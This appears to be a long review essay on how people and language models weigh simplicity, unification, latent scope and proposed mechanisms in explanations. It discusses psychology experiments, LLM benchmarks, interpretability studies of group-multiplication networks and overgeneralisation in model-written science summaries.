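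In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo tested whether people judge an explanation's simplicity by its total number of causes or by how many of those causes are unexplained, again using invented alien diseases. Across four experiments, people preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes, not fewer causes overall. Evidence for the more complex explanation weakened this preference but did not remove it. Pacer and Lombrozo also varied whether people explained the symptoms before or after estimating frequencies, and concluded that committing to a simple but less likely explanation distorts memory.

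Counting unexplained causes is usually the better guide to probability. Suppose 1 person in 20 has depression, which always causes both insomnia and appetite loss, while 1 in 10 develops insomnia for other reasons and 1 in 10 loses their appetite for other reasons. Depression and its two effects then have a probability of 1/20, compared with about 1/100 for the two conditions arising separately. The depression explanation is about five times as probable, even though it includes more causes in total. But if depression produced both conditions in only one case in ten, its probability as the explanation would fall to 1/200, and the separate causes would be about twice as probable. Pacer and Lombrozo found that people's preferences shift in the right direction, favoring the single unexplained cause more when it was strongly linked to its effects.

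Any count also depends on vocabulary. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that an equation can be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another. A circle centered at the origin is a constant radius in polar coordinates but needs two squared terms in Cartesian coordinates. Similarly, if a model coins one name for two faults that sometimes occur together, its explanation goes from two causes to one, but the probability of the faults doesn't change.

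### Why people favour fewer causes

People may use simplicity to estimate a probability that is hard to work out. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, gave 233 adults the alien scenario without frequencies and asked them to rate either how probable or how satisfying each explanation was. The participants also estimated the inputs to Bayes' rule, giving the single disease a higher prior than the pair (33% against 23% on average) and a higher likelihood (81% against 66%). When asked for the final probability, they rated the single disease about 35 points higher than the pair. After a statistical adjustment for their own priors and likelihoods, the difference was still about 27 points.

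Some of that remainder may be legitimate. Bayes' rule multiplies its inputs, and the average answers imply odds of about 1.8 to 1 for the single disease. If nothing else could be the cause, that is 64% against 36%, a gap of 28 points. Comparison with a second study, in which another 233 people received the priors and likelihoods as numbers, is more informative. Simplicity affected probability ratings less in that study, as expected if people use it to avoid a difficult calculation, but its effect on how satisfying the explanations seemed hardly changed. Part of the appeal of a simple explanation therefore seems unrelated to estimating its probability.

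Another possibility is that people forget the causes that an explanation leaves out. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, use the example of a museum clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs (A) would cause both problems. Worn gears (B) would make it run slow, and a winding malfunction (C) would make it skip. If the three causes are independent and certain to produce their effects, then the odds between the full explanations, with the absences included, are:

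P(A only) / P(B and C only) = odds(A) / [odds(B) × odds(C)]

Here odds(A) means P(A) / (1 − P(A)), and likewise for the others. If each fault is present in 20% of clocks, each has odds of 1/4, and the single fault is four times as probable as the pair. If each is present in 80% of clocks, each has odds of 4, and the pair is four times as probable as the single fault, because a clock is unlikely to lack two such common faults. But someone who ignores the probability that the other faults are absent compares 80% for A with 80% × 80%, or 64%, for B and C, and so still picks the single fault.

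In three studies with 982 people in total, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo used cases like the 80% clock, where the two ways of reasoning disagree. The explanations explicitly included the absent causes, so participants compared "A and not B and not C" with "B and C and not A". People still tended to ignore the absent causes, which can make them prefer the simple explanation even when it is less probable. The tendency weakened when an absence was necessary for the effect, or when the scenario described the absence as a cause of some other effect.

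This also matters for the alien diseases. Lombrozo calculated the odds without counting the absence of the other diseases, reasoning that people would read "Tritchet's syndrome" as leaving open whether the alien had the other two. In the 1:10 condition, each of those two affected more than four-fifths of the aliens, and 39% of the students chose "Tritchet's syndrome". If that answer means Tritchet's syndrome alone, the odds against it were about 290 to 1.

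*How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied flexibility instead of the number of causes. Participants saw ten dots scattered around a hidden centre and had to say which of two shapes the centre lay on. A line is more flexible than a point, because the centre could be anywhere along it. Dots midway between the two are therefore better evidence for the point, by the same reasoning that favoured the fair coin over the coin of unknown bias. The 202 participants were split into four groups, each tested on a different kind of flexibility. They penalised some kinds far too heavily and almost overlooked another. On a scale where 0 means ignoring flexibility and 1 means penalising it by the ideal amount, they scored 4.7 for the number of dimensions, 2.2 for a feature of shape called robustness, 1.1 for boundaries and 0.2 for volume.

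The researchers then told a new group to pick the shape nearest the middle of the dots, which makes flexibility irrelevant. The preferences largely persisted, at 2.3, 2.3, 0.9 and 0.2. Artificial neural networks trained on the original task learned close to the ideal penalties, while those trained on the new task learned to apply almost none. The networks were small, purpose-built and trained on correct answers, whereas people got feedback only after every hundred trials. The result shows that a network does not necessarily have a built-in preference for simplicity that persists when training gives it no use. It does not show what a language model learns from text written by people who have that preference.

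### When people prefer more causes

People often like complicated explanations when they are answering real-world questions. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) discusses work by Zemla and colleagues (2017), who asked people questions such as why China's population had not fallen after 35 years of a one-child policy. One short answer was that ethnic minorities and rural people were exempt. Another was that people were living longer and richer couples could pay the fine. Participants preferred an answer that combined the two.

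This conflicts less with the alien experiments than it first appears to. Tritchet's syndrome alone can produce both of Treda's symptoms, so adding Morad's disease would explain nothing further. An exemption for minorities accounts for only part of China's population growth, and longer lives account for another part, so a reader who wants to know why the population kept growing has good reason to want both causes. Preferring the combined answer can still lead to error, because it can never be more probable than either half. A reader who takes the extra causes as a sign that the answer is true is making the opposite mistake to the students who chose Tritchet's syndrome.

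Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. In their first study, 286 people read short accounts of events such as a university having a great year. Each account gave either one detail, such as a high national ranking, or three. On a scale from 1 to 9, people expected a satisfying explanation to rate 5.6 for complexity when the account gave three details and 5.0 when it gave one. The difference was small, but the pattern also appeared when people wrote their own explanations and when they judged ones they were given. If models share this tendency, an agent may look for an elaborate explanation of a messy result that has a single, simple cause, such as a mislabelled column.

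People's preference for simple explanations also depends on the causal arrangement. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* found that 544 adults strongly preferred one cause to two when there were two independent effects to explain. The preference was modest when the two causes were jointly enough to produce one effect, and it reversed under another arrangement. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2018), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, suggest that both preferences exist because people give simpler explanations higher priors but may expect more complex ones to account better for the data. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo instead found that people gave the simpler explanation the higher likelihood, and a follow-up suggested that the difference came from whether the scenario implied that the effects were independent. People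 therefore have no single bias towards simplicity that a language model could have inherited.

### What language models do

Research on language models has mostly used tasks in which the simpler hypothesis is also the correct one. In an early example, *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 to explain each of two possible answers to everyday questions about cause and effect. Explanations of the wrong answers had on average 6% more reasoning steps and introduced 10% more new concepts. Choosing the answer with the simpler explanation, by either measure, was right 53% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A score that combined simplicity with other features, such as hedging words, reached 77%. Simplicity was thus weak evidence that an answer was correct. The explanations of wrong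 answers may have been longer because the models needed more steps and concepts to justify answers they already rated as unlikely. In that case, the extra length would reflect the models' knowledge of the facts and would be little evidence about simplicity in general.

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) tested for a preference for simpler rules. When GPT-4 saw examples that fitted both a rule that copied a single input and a rule that took the majority of three other inputs, it applied the single-input rule to new cases. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, it used that rule instead. This is how a reasoner should behave if simpler rules have higher priors that data can outweigh, though the task didn't determine what those priors should be.

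*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025; revised March 2026) is the most thorough test. A program invents a tree of categories with nonsense names, along with members and properties. It hides some of the statements that define this world (its axioms) and generates observations that the hidden statements would explain. The model has to supply the missing statements. In one easy question, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are "rainy". The simplest hypothesis is that dalpists are rainy. A model could also say that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy, which covers the same observations with three statements.

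Sun and Saparov score answers in three ways. Weak accuracy is the share of answers that explain every observation. Strong accuracy is the share that match the hidden statements exactly. The quality score measures how much explanatory work each hypothesis does:

quality = (average uses per hypothesis in the answer) / (average uses per hypothesis in the hidden set)

A statement is "used" once each time it appears in the proof of an observation, and an answer scores 0 unless it explains every observation. In the worked example, the hidden statements are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy and that all rodents are mammals. Each is used three times, so the average is 3. A model answers with five statements. It gets the first two right, but replaces the statement about rodents with one about rats and one about squirrels, and adds that all cats are hairy. Its statements are used 3, 3,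 2, 1 and 1 times, an average of 2. Dividing this by the hidden statements' average of 3 gives a quality of 0.67.

They tested seven models: GPT-5.4, o3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. With one hidden statement and a tree of height 1, every model scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. Taller trees were harder, though how much harder depended on the task. At height 4, Gemma explained the observations in nearly half of the questions about which category an individual belonged to, but in only about 10% of those about which category contained another. Questions with several hidden statements were harder still:

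| Tree height | Statements given | Observations | Hidden statements | Result without worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | Accuracy above 80% |
| 2 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 3.5 | Below 50%, except for GPT-4o |
| 3 | 25.5 | 15.2 | 4.6 | Lower accuracy and quality for all models |
| 4 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 6.6 | Weak accuracy of at least 20%; very low strong accuracy and quality |

GPT-5.4 and o3, which produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, did consistently better than Llama 3 70B. They too explained the observations (weak accuracy) much more often than they found the simplest explanation (strong accuracy). At low tree heights, their weak accuracy was often nearly perfect, while their strong accuracy was notably lower. Eight worked examples from trees of the same height improved strong accuracy and quality at heights 3 and 4, but examples from the easiest questions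 did not help much. Newer models may well score higher throughout.

Sun and Saparov read 200 answers to identify common errors and then had GPT-4o classify the rest. Unnecessary hypotheses were the most frequent error at every height. For example, a model that had been told that dropants are gompers might state that every gomper is rainy and then add that every dropant is rainy. Other answers reversed a relationship (all mammals are cats), repeated an observation as though it were an explanation, or mentioned things that were not in the question.

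These models produced too many hypotheses, which is the opposite of a simplicity bias. It is less clear that they made errors of probability. If all gompers are rainy, then all dropants are rainy too, so the extra statement is redundant, but it doesn't make the answer less probable. Everything in the answer that scored 0.67 also follows from the three hidden statements, because rats and squirrels are rodents and cats are mammals. That answer is therefore at least as likely to be true as the three statements together.

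Sun and Saparov justify their score by assuming that a theory with fewer axioms has a higher prior. This works if, in the longer theory, rats and squirrels are mammals and rodents in general are not, but it fails if that theory just leaves out other rodents. People comparing "A" with "B and C" face the same ambiguity about whether leaving something out of an explanation means denying it. A model that sticks to rats and squirrels might be poor at searching the tree, or it might be avoiding a generalisation that the observations don't establish, which would be closer to a preference for narrow scope. The benchmark marks both as low quality because its program has made the general rule true.

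It also doesn't show how well people would find hypotheses themselves. Three annotators with graduate degrees each chose between three ready-made hypotheses for 100 questions. The quality score agreed with their majority choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for choosing by length alone. This supports the score as a measure of what people consider a good, concise explanation.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 students on 11 questions about two independent causes of one effect. People tend to make two mistakes on such questions. When the effect has occurred, learning that one cause is present should make the other less probable, which psychologists call explaining away, but people don't lower the probability enough. They also treat independent causes as though one made the other more likely. Most of the models explained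 away much more strongly than the students did, and only a minority made the second mistake.

Strong explaining away could be mistaken for a preference for single causes. Suppose each of two causes is present 30% of the time, each always produces the effect, and nothing else can produce it. When the effect occurs, the probability of the second cause is 100% if the first is absent and 30% if the first is present. The correct difference is therefore 70 points, and a model that gives this answer is not biased. The students' difference was about 10 points. Dettki and colleagues did not specify how common the causes were, so there is no correct figure to compare either group with.

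They did find that most models relied more than people did on the stated causes and allowed less for unstated ones. This may be correct in a puzzle, but it may be a mistake in a laboratory, where the list of causes is rarely complete. It is closer to the problem of the bad lot than to a preference for simplicity. Irrelevant text in the prompt weakened explaining away in many models, and asking them to reason step by step largely restored it.

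Models acting as judges may be biased towards complexity. *BiasScope* (2026) looks for biases in LLM judges. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, it identified a tendency to prefer complex or sophisticated solutions even when simpler ones work at least as well. Its list of biases also includes a preference for familiar concepts, which can favour simpler explanations over more rigorous ones. The list doesn't give the size of either tendency, so it doesn't show which would have more influence when a judge compares two hypotheses.

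### The case nobody has tested

None of these experiments, and apparently no other published study, gives a language model the choice Lombrozo gave her students, between a simple explanation and a more complex one that the stated frequencies make more probable. In Sun and Saparov's benchmark the simplest hypothesis is always correct by design, so a model with an indiscriminate preference for simplicity would score well. The models' poor scores are some evidence against such a preference, but only for a task where the simple answer is hard to find, whereas in research it is often the first to come to mind.

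The experiment would be easy to run. Suppose a neural network's training run shows sudden jumps in error and also slows down. According to the records, a faulty memory card, present in 1 run in 1,000, causes both problems. A corrupted data file, present in 1 run in 20, causes the jumps, and network congestion, also present in 1 run in 20, causes the slowdown. If the faults are independent, and the calculation includes the chance that the other faults are absent, the probability is about 27% that the memory card alone is responsible and 73% that the other two are. If a model gave single causes the same 4-to-1 advantage over these odds as the students did, it would put the card at about 59%. As in the earlier power-supply example, a control version would replace the pair with a single fault of the same probability. The wording should be new, because the puzzle about Treda and her minttels was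 published in 2007 and models may have learned it along with its answer.

Current models can multiply 1/20 by 1/20, so a version with all the numbers in one paragraph might find no bias. Lombrozo's students lost most of their bias when someone did the multiplication for them. A harder version would scatter the same information through hundreds of log entries, so that an agent would have to realize it needs the frequencies and count them. Asking the agent afterwards how often the memory card had failed would show whether its diagnosis had distorted its summary of the log, as the students' diagnoses distorted their memories. Another version could make the faults common, present in 80% of runs, to test whether the agent overlooks what an explanation implies is absent.

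Real research often has no frequencies to count. The closest substitute is a set of past problems with confirmed causes. If 40% of the failures in a laboratory's records had two or more independent causes, an agent that saw only the early evidence and proposed a single cause for 90% of the failures would be oversimplifying, even if each diagnosis looked reasonable on its own.

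## Unification and breadth

An explanation that traces two faults to one cause is simpler than one that needs two causes, and it also links the faults. Suppose two laboratory sensors fail on the same day. One explanation is that they share a weak power supply, which knocks out both on 20% of days and neither on the rest. The other is that both sensors are worn, and each fails independently on half of all days. Both explanations cover both failures, so they have the same breadth. Only the power supply explanation unifies the failures, because it implies that if one sensor fails, the other must fail too. If a heater on a separate circuit also broke that day, adding "and the heater blew a fuse" to either explanation would increase its breadth but not its unification.

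### Explaining facts separately and together

Wojtowicz and DeDeo call the two parts of the likelihood descriptiveness, for the facts taken separately, and co-explanation, for the links between them. For an explanation E and observations x₁ to xₙ, descriptiveness is the first term on the right and co-explanation is the second:

log P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) = Σ log P(xᵢ | E) + log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / Π P(xᵢ | E)]

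Without the logarithms, the two parts multiply to give the likelihood:

| Explanation | Each failure alone | Descriptiveness | Co-explanation | Both failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared power supply | 20% | 20% × 20% = 4% | 5 | 20% |
| Two worn sensors | 50% | 50% × 50% = 25% | 1 | 25% |

The power supply has far more co-explanation, but the worn sensors make the data more probable. If the two explanations started out equally probable, the power supply now has a probability of 20/45, or 44%. An analyst who is impressed by the link and multiplies by the co-explanation a second time gets odds of 4 to 1 for the power supply, or 80%. This is the same mistake as giving the fair coin a simplicity bonus that its likelihood already includes.

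The amount of co-explanation also depends on how the laboratory keeps its records. If the log has a single entry for the number of failed sensors, there is only one observation, so there is nothing to link. Both explanations then have a co-explanation of 1, while the likelihoods are still 20% and 25%. Wojtowicz and DeDeo make a similar point about doctors who might record temperature minus blood oxygen instead of recording each separately. A bonus for linking facts would therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of what to record.

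They reserve "unification" for the average co-explanation that an explanation would provide if it were true, which anyone can calculate before seeing data. The power supply explanation provides 2.3 bits (using base-2 logarithms) on the 20% of days when both sensors fail and 0.3 bits on the other days, an average of about 0.7, while the worn sensor explanation provides none. Unification can be useful even when it doesn't make a theory more probable, because it gives researchers more to test. A theory about ten separate quantities can be wrong about any of the ten, but one that connects them can also be wrong about any of the 45 pairs.

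### Conspiracy theories

In Wojtowicz and DeDeo's account, conspiracy theorists overvalue co-explanation. They trace odd details that the official story leaves as coincidences to the same hidden plotters. The theory then needs many secret actors, and a cover-up to explain every piece of contrary evidence. People who believe one conspiracy theory also tend to believe others, which would make sense if they had a lasting habit of weighing explanations this way. Some conspiracies are real, though, so a theory isn't wrong just because it connects everything.

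Hattersley, Orchinik and colleagues, in *Individual Preferences for descriptiveness and co-explanation in evaluating explanations*, tested whether people who believe conspiracy theories prefer co-explanation. They asked 109 students which of two variants of a virus had caused each alien patient's three symptoms. The students could see the symptoms of 19 earlier patients with each variant. In one trial, counting the new patient as the twentieth, the symptoms affected 70%, 50% and 50% of patients with the first variant, and each affected 50% of those with the second. Descriptiveness was therefore 0.175 for the first and 0.125 for the second. All three symptoms occurred together in 1 patient in 20 with either variant, so co-explanation was about 0.29 for the first and 0.4 for the second.

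Students chose the more descriptive variant 64% of the time on average, and a larger difference in descriptiveness did not strengthen the preference. Their choices were unrelated to their scores on a questionnaire about conspiracy beliefs (a correlation of −0.07).

This is only weak evidence against the account. The two variants always made the symptoms equally probable, so the experiment could not test whether students would accept a worse explanation because it linked the symptoms. In the trial above, both co-explanation figures are below 1, which means the symptoms occurred together less often than chance would predict. Neither variant linked them in the way a conspiracy theory links events. The 41% of students who said they had picked the variant in which more patients had two symptoms at once may have preferred connected facts, but that variant was also always the more descriptive one,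 as Hattersley and colleagues acknowledge. It remains plausible that conspiracy theorists overvalue co-explanation, but this experiment neither supports that idea nor rules it out.

### Predictions that nobody has checked

People do judge broader explanations more probable when they know all the symptoms. Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020), in *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?*, asked students how probable it was that a patient had a given disease. The students gave much higher estimates when the disease accounted for both of the patient's symptoms than when it accounted for one, which is the right direction. The number of diseases in the explanation made no difference in the first group, and only a small difference in a second group to whom the researchers had explained the idea of simplicity. The students already had the joint probability of the two diseases, so,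 like Lombrozo's students who had the multiplication done for them, they had less need to use simplicity to estimate probability.

The preference for breadth reverses when some of the predicted symptoms are unverified. Psychologists call the number of such predictions an explanation's latent scope. In *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010) gave people problems like this one. Disease N always causes abnormal alanine levels, disease B always causes abnormal levels of both alanine and valine, and nothing else causes either abnormality. A patient's alanine is abnormal, and the valine result has not come back. Participants rated N as more likely than B. In other versions, with magic spells in place of diseases, people chose the narrower explanation on 72% of problems when they wrote their own answers, and on 80% when they had to pick one of two equally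 common spells.

If the diseases are equally common, this preference has no basis in probability. Writing A for the abnormal alanine, Bayes' rule gives:

P(B | A) / P(N | A) = [P(B) / P(N)] × [P(A | B) / P(A | N)] = 1 × 1 = 1

Valine does not appear in the calculation because nobody has measured it. Each disease has a probability of 50%.

People may go wrong by guessing the missing result from how common it is among all patients. Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 10 have N and 10 others have B. Of the 20 patients with abnormal alanine, 10 also have abnormal valine, so there is a 50% chance that this patient's valine is abnormal. Someone who instead used the 1% rate among all 1,000 patients might assume that this patient's valine is normal, which would rule out B.

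Children show the same preference. In *Probabilistic Versus Heuristic Accounts of Explanation in Children* (2015), Johnston, Johnson and colleagues showed four- and five-year-olds a machine with a fan and a light. One colour of coin started only the fan, and another started the fan and turned on the light. The experimenter covered the light, drew a coin from a bag with five of each colour and put it in the machine, and the fan started. Of 31 children, 24 guessed it was a fan-only coin. When the bag held eight two-effect coins and two fan-only coins, 11 of 32 still guessed fan-only.

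Researchers disagree about whether adults really make a mistake. Stephan (2023), in *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias in explanatory reasoning*, ran six experiments with 2,200 people. The bias was strong when participants had to choose one explanation but weak at best when they could answer that both were equally likely, and only a fraction reasoned fallaciously. Some had a sensible reason for the narrow answer. In one scenario, half of a tribe are hunters, who carry spears, and half are fishermen, who carry spears and nets. A traveller meets a man with a spear and doesn't know whether he has a net. If the traveller would notice a net 80% of the time, not noticing one makes the man five times as likely to be a hunter as a fisherman.

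Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The latent scope bias*, replied with a review of 44 studies, most of which found the preference, including several that let people say the explanations were equally likely. In two new studies where people could write any answer, they gave the narrow explanation 55% and 62% of the time, and about a third of their answers were noncommittal, which is correct. A forced choice therefore can't be the whole cause. However, participants in the new studies weren't told why some symptoms were unconfirmed, so they could still have assumed that a doctor would have noticed those symptoms if patients had them. In one of Stephan's studies, the preference was no longer statistically significant when participants learned that someone had spilled coffee on the results. Other studies in the review found that giving a reason for the missing information made no difference.

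In most of these experiments, the two explanations are also equally probable, so someone forced to choose loses nothing by always choosing the narrow one. Few experiments test the more informative case, in which the broad explanation is more probable. About a third of the children chose the narrow explanation when the odds were 4 to 1 against it. The adults in Khemlani and colleagues' hospital experiment favoured it overall, even though the frequencies varied from 2 to 1 in its favour to 2 to 1 against, but there were only 25 of them. The bias can probably decide close cases, but it is uncertain how strong the evidence must be to overcome it.

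In research, this preference would penalise hypotheses for being testable. Suppose two hypotheses fit the existing data equally well, and one also predicts the result of an experiment planned for next month. That prediction is a reason to run the experiment, but a reviewer or LLM judge with this bias would rate the hypothesis that makes it lower before anyone had run the experiment. The hospital problem would show whether a model has this bias. If the frequencies are stated and the valine result is pending, the model should assign B the same probability whether or not the description of B mentions valine.

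### Three explanations of the same networks

Unification was also at issue in a dispute about how small neural networks learn a kind of arithmetic. Human researchers proposed all the explanations, and AI systems were only the subject of study.

The networks learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. The 120 possible rearrangements form what mathematicians call a group. Doing one after another always gives one of the 120, called their product, and each has an inverse that undoes it. Given two rearrangements, a network had to output their product. Each network had one hidden layer of units called neurons. A neuron adds a number that depends on the first input to one that depends on the second, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

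*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained the networks with representation theory, which replaces the elements of a group with matrices (grids of numbers) that multiply in the same way. On this account, a network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and compares the result with each possible answer. The comparison uses the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, which is largest for the correct answer. In the main network, two sets of matrices accounted for about 85% of the variation in the outputs. Deleting the part of the hidden layer's activity that matched the product of the larger matrices ruined performance. The explanation was also unusually unified. The same procedure works for any finite group, and an earlier account of how networks add numbers on a clock face is a special case of it. Chughtai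 and colleagues reported finding the procedure in networks trained on seven different groups.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. Their account uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one, such as the 24 rearrangements that leave the fifth object in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed rearrangement gives a coset, such as the 24 rearrangements that put the fifth object first. They found that nearly every neuron responded almost identically to all members of a coset. The numbers from the two inputs cancelled when the product belonged to a particular coset, so a group of neurons could indicate, for instance, whether the fifth object came first. Twenty-five such facts, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough to identify the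 answer.

This procedure does not multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks did so, apart from a trivial case that tracks whether a rearrangement is odd or even. They argued that most of the evidence for the representation account would also appear if the networks used cosets. They also tested their own account by reversing the sign of one input's numbers, which should stop them cancelling the other input's numbers. Accuracy fell to zero. When they reversed the signs for both inputs, accuracy stayed at 100%, as their account predicted.

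Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, tested how complete an explanation was by turning it into a proof about the network's accuracy:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that works exactly as described.
2. For each pair of inputs, work out the least by which the idealised network scores the right answer above every wrong one.
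3. Work out the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the difference in step 3. The real network must get these right.

The result is a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound holds even if the explanation is false, but a false or incomplete explanation usually gives a low bound. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy without any explanation, so a proof must be faster than that to show understanding. Wu and colleagues call such a proof compact.

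They also proposed a third explanation that combines the other two. A network's matrices move a small set of points among themselves, just as the rearrangements move the five objects. In the main example, these are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Each neuron handles one pair of points, counting a point paired with itself, so a full set needs at least 25 neurons. This structure explains why the neurons fit both the matrix description and the coset description. The table gives the results for 100 networks.

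| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | Not given |
| Combined explanation, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Combined explanation, the 55 networks with no known departure from it | 91.7% | Not given |

Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from the representation account either, and they say it treats the hidden layer's calculation as a black box. The phrase "multiplies them in the hidden layer" makes the account sound complete, but it doesn't explain how neurons that only add numbers and cut off negative ones could multiply matrices, which is the hard part of the question. The coset account also had gaps. Many different sets of numbers would cancel in the right cases, but only some would let the network perform well.

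A bound of 0% does not refute the coset account, because the proof assumes the worst about everything the account leaves open, and Wu and colleagues say they may have been more pessimistic than necessary. But they do give a reason to discount the earlier evidence for the account. When they repeated Stander and colleagues' alterations on a network that could not have worked as the account describes, the results went in the same direction, so such results should hardly raise anyone's confidence in it.

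The proofs also exposed gaps in the combined explanation. All the networks had the properties that the two earlier papers described, but for about half of them the proofs gave a bound near zero. Many of these networks did not fit the combined explanation, for example because they lacked neurons for some pairs of points. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks.

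### A case for seeking more unification

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that explanatory virtues indicate truth when researchers define them properly, and that research on the inner workings of neural networks has put too little emphasis on simplicity and unification. They point out that the field has many ways to produce explanations but no agreed way to judge them. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework draws its criteria from Bayesian reasoning, Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch and philosophers who explain events by general laws. They think compact proofs, which Jaburi also worked on, are promising because they take several virtues into account at once. They also recommend looking for principles that hold across many networks, which would save researchers from explaining each new network from scratch.

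The dispute over the group networks supports part of this. The explanation that combined the two earlier ones gave the best bounds. It also explained why networks learn one set of four-dimensional matrices much more often than another set of the same size. Chughtai and colleagues had expected size to determine which sets were simple enough to learn. On the combined explanation, the common set needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100, so the number of neurons needed is a better measure of simplicity here than size.

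But these researchers already had a unifying explanation. The 2023 explanation covered every finite group and absorbed an earlier theory, but left out how the central step worked. The best-supported explanation claims to cover fewer networks than either of its rivals. The strongest part of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's case is their requirement that virtues be properly defined. A reader can find an explanation simple or unifying without examining a network, but has to run a compact proof on the network's actual numbers to learn how fast the proof runs and how high a bound it gives. Defined this way, simplicity counts in an explanation's favour only if the explanation also fits the network.

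### Summaries that broaden findings

A summary can broaden a finding by changing a few words. "The drug reduced pain in 120 adults over twelve weeks" becomes "the drug reduces pain", which also covers children, older patients and longer treatment. If there is a 90% chance that the drug really worked in the trial, and a 60% chance that it works in general given that it did, the broader claim has only a 54% chance of being true.

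Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it dropped the limits on who or what a finding applied to, turned a past result into a present-tense fact, or turned a description into a recommendation. Most models broadened findings even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although all ten are now out of date.

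These results do not show that the models broadened findings because broad claims make better explanations. A model asked for a short text may drop qualifications just to save space, or because it learned from press releases and news stories that leave them out. Researchers could test this by giving a model the original paper and asking how likely the result is to hold in a group that the study excluded. If the model gives a suitably low probability but still writes "the drug reduces pain", the problem is in its writing. If it gives a high probability, it has drawn the broader conclusion itself.

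Someone who reads only the summary gets the broader claim in either case. An agent similarly overgeneralizes its own findings when it tests one setting and reports a general result. A reviewer can check for this without judging the explanation, by comparing the people, conditions and time period in each sentence of the summary with those in the study.

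## Mechanisms and stories

A finding combined with a proposed mechanism can't be more probable than the finding alone. Suppose a new drug has a 30% chance of lowering blood pressure and, if it does, a 40% chance of doing so by relaxing the arteries. The chance that it lowers blood pressure by relaxing the arteries is then 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%.

Evidence for the effect may provide little support for the mechanism. If a trial raises the probability of the effect to 90% but measures nothing about the arteries, the probability of the whole claim rises to 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. This is three times as high as before, but the claim is still more likely to be false than true. A reader who sees the effect and the mechanism in the same sentence may assign 90% to both.

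*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long et al., 2026) found that 70.2% of a random sample of recent papers from leading natural-science journals offered a mechanism as part of their explanation. A model trained on papers like these may add a mechanism to its own results whether or not it tested one.

### When a cause makes a claim feel likelier

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a combined claim more probable than one of its parts, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known problem, participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. A large majority chose the second answer, which cannot be more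 probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

Another of their problems is closer to a mechanism claim. One group estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. A second group estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the first group should have counted floods caused by California earthquakes along with all the others. Some of the answers about Linda may not be reasoning errors, because a participant could take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. The flood estimates can't be explained that way, since neither group saw the other's statement.

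In a 1991 review of experiments, the psychologist Derek Koehler described a related effect in which people become more confident in a hypothesis after explaining why it might be true or just imagining that it is. Koehler argued that the task makes them temporarily treat the hypothesis as true and see the evidence and the alternatives from that point of view. In the drug example, someone subject to this effect raises the 30% itself after working out how the drug might relax the arteries, whereas the conjunction fallacy leads people to rate the whole claim above 30%.

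Finding a plausible mechanism for an effect can reasonably raise the probability that the effect is real. Suppose a researcher can find a plausible mechanism for 95% of real effects but for only 30% of spurious ones. Finding one should raise that probability from 30% to 58%. But if the researcher can also find a mechanism for 90% of spurious effects, the probability should rise only from 30% to 31%. Language models know the background of most fields and write fluently about it, so they are probably closer to the second case.

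### What textbook problems can't show

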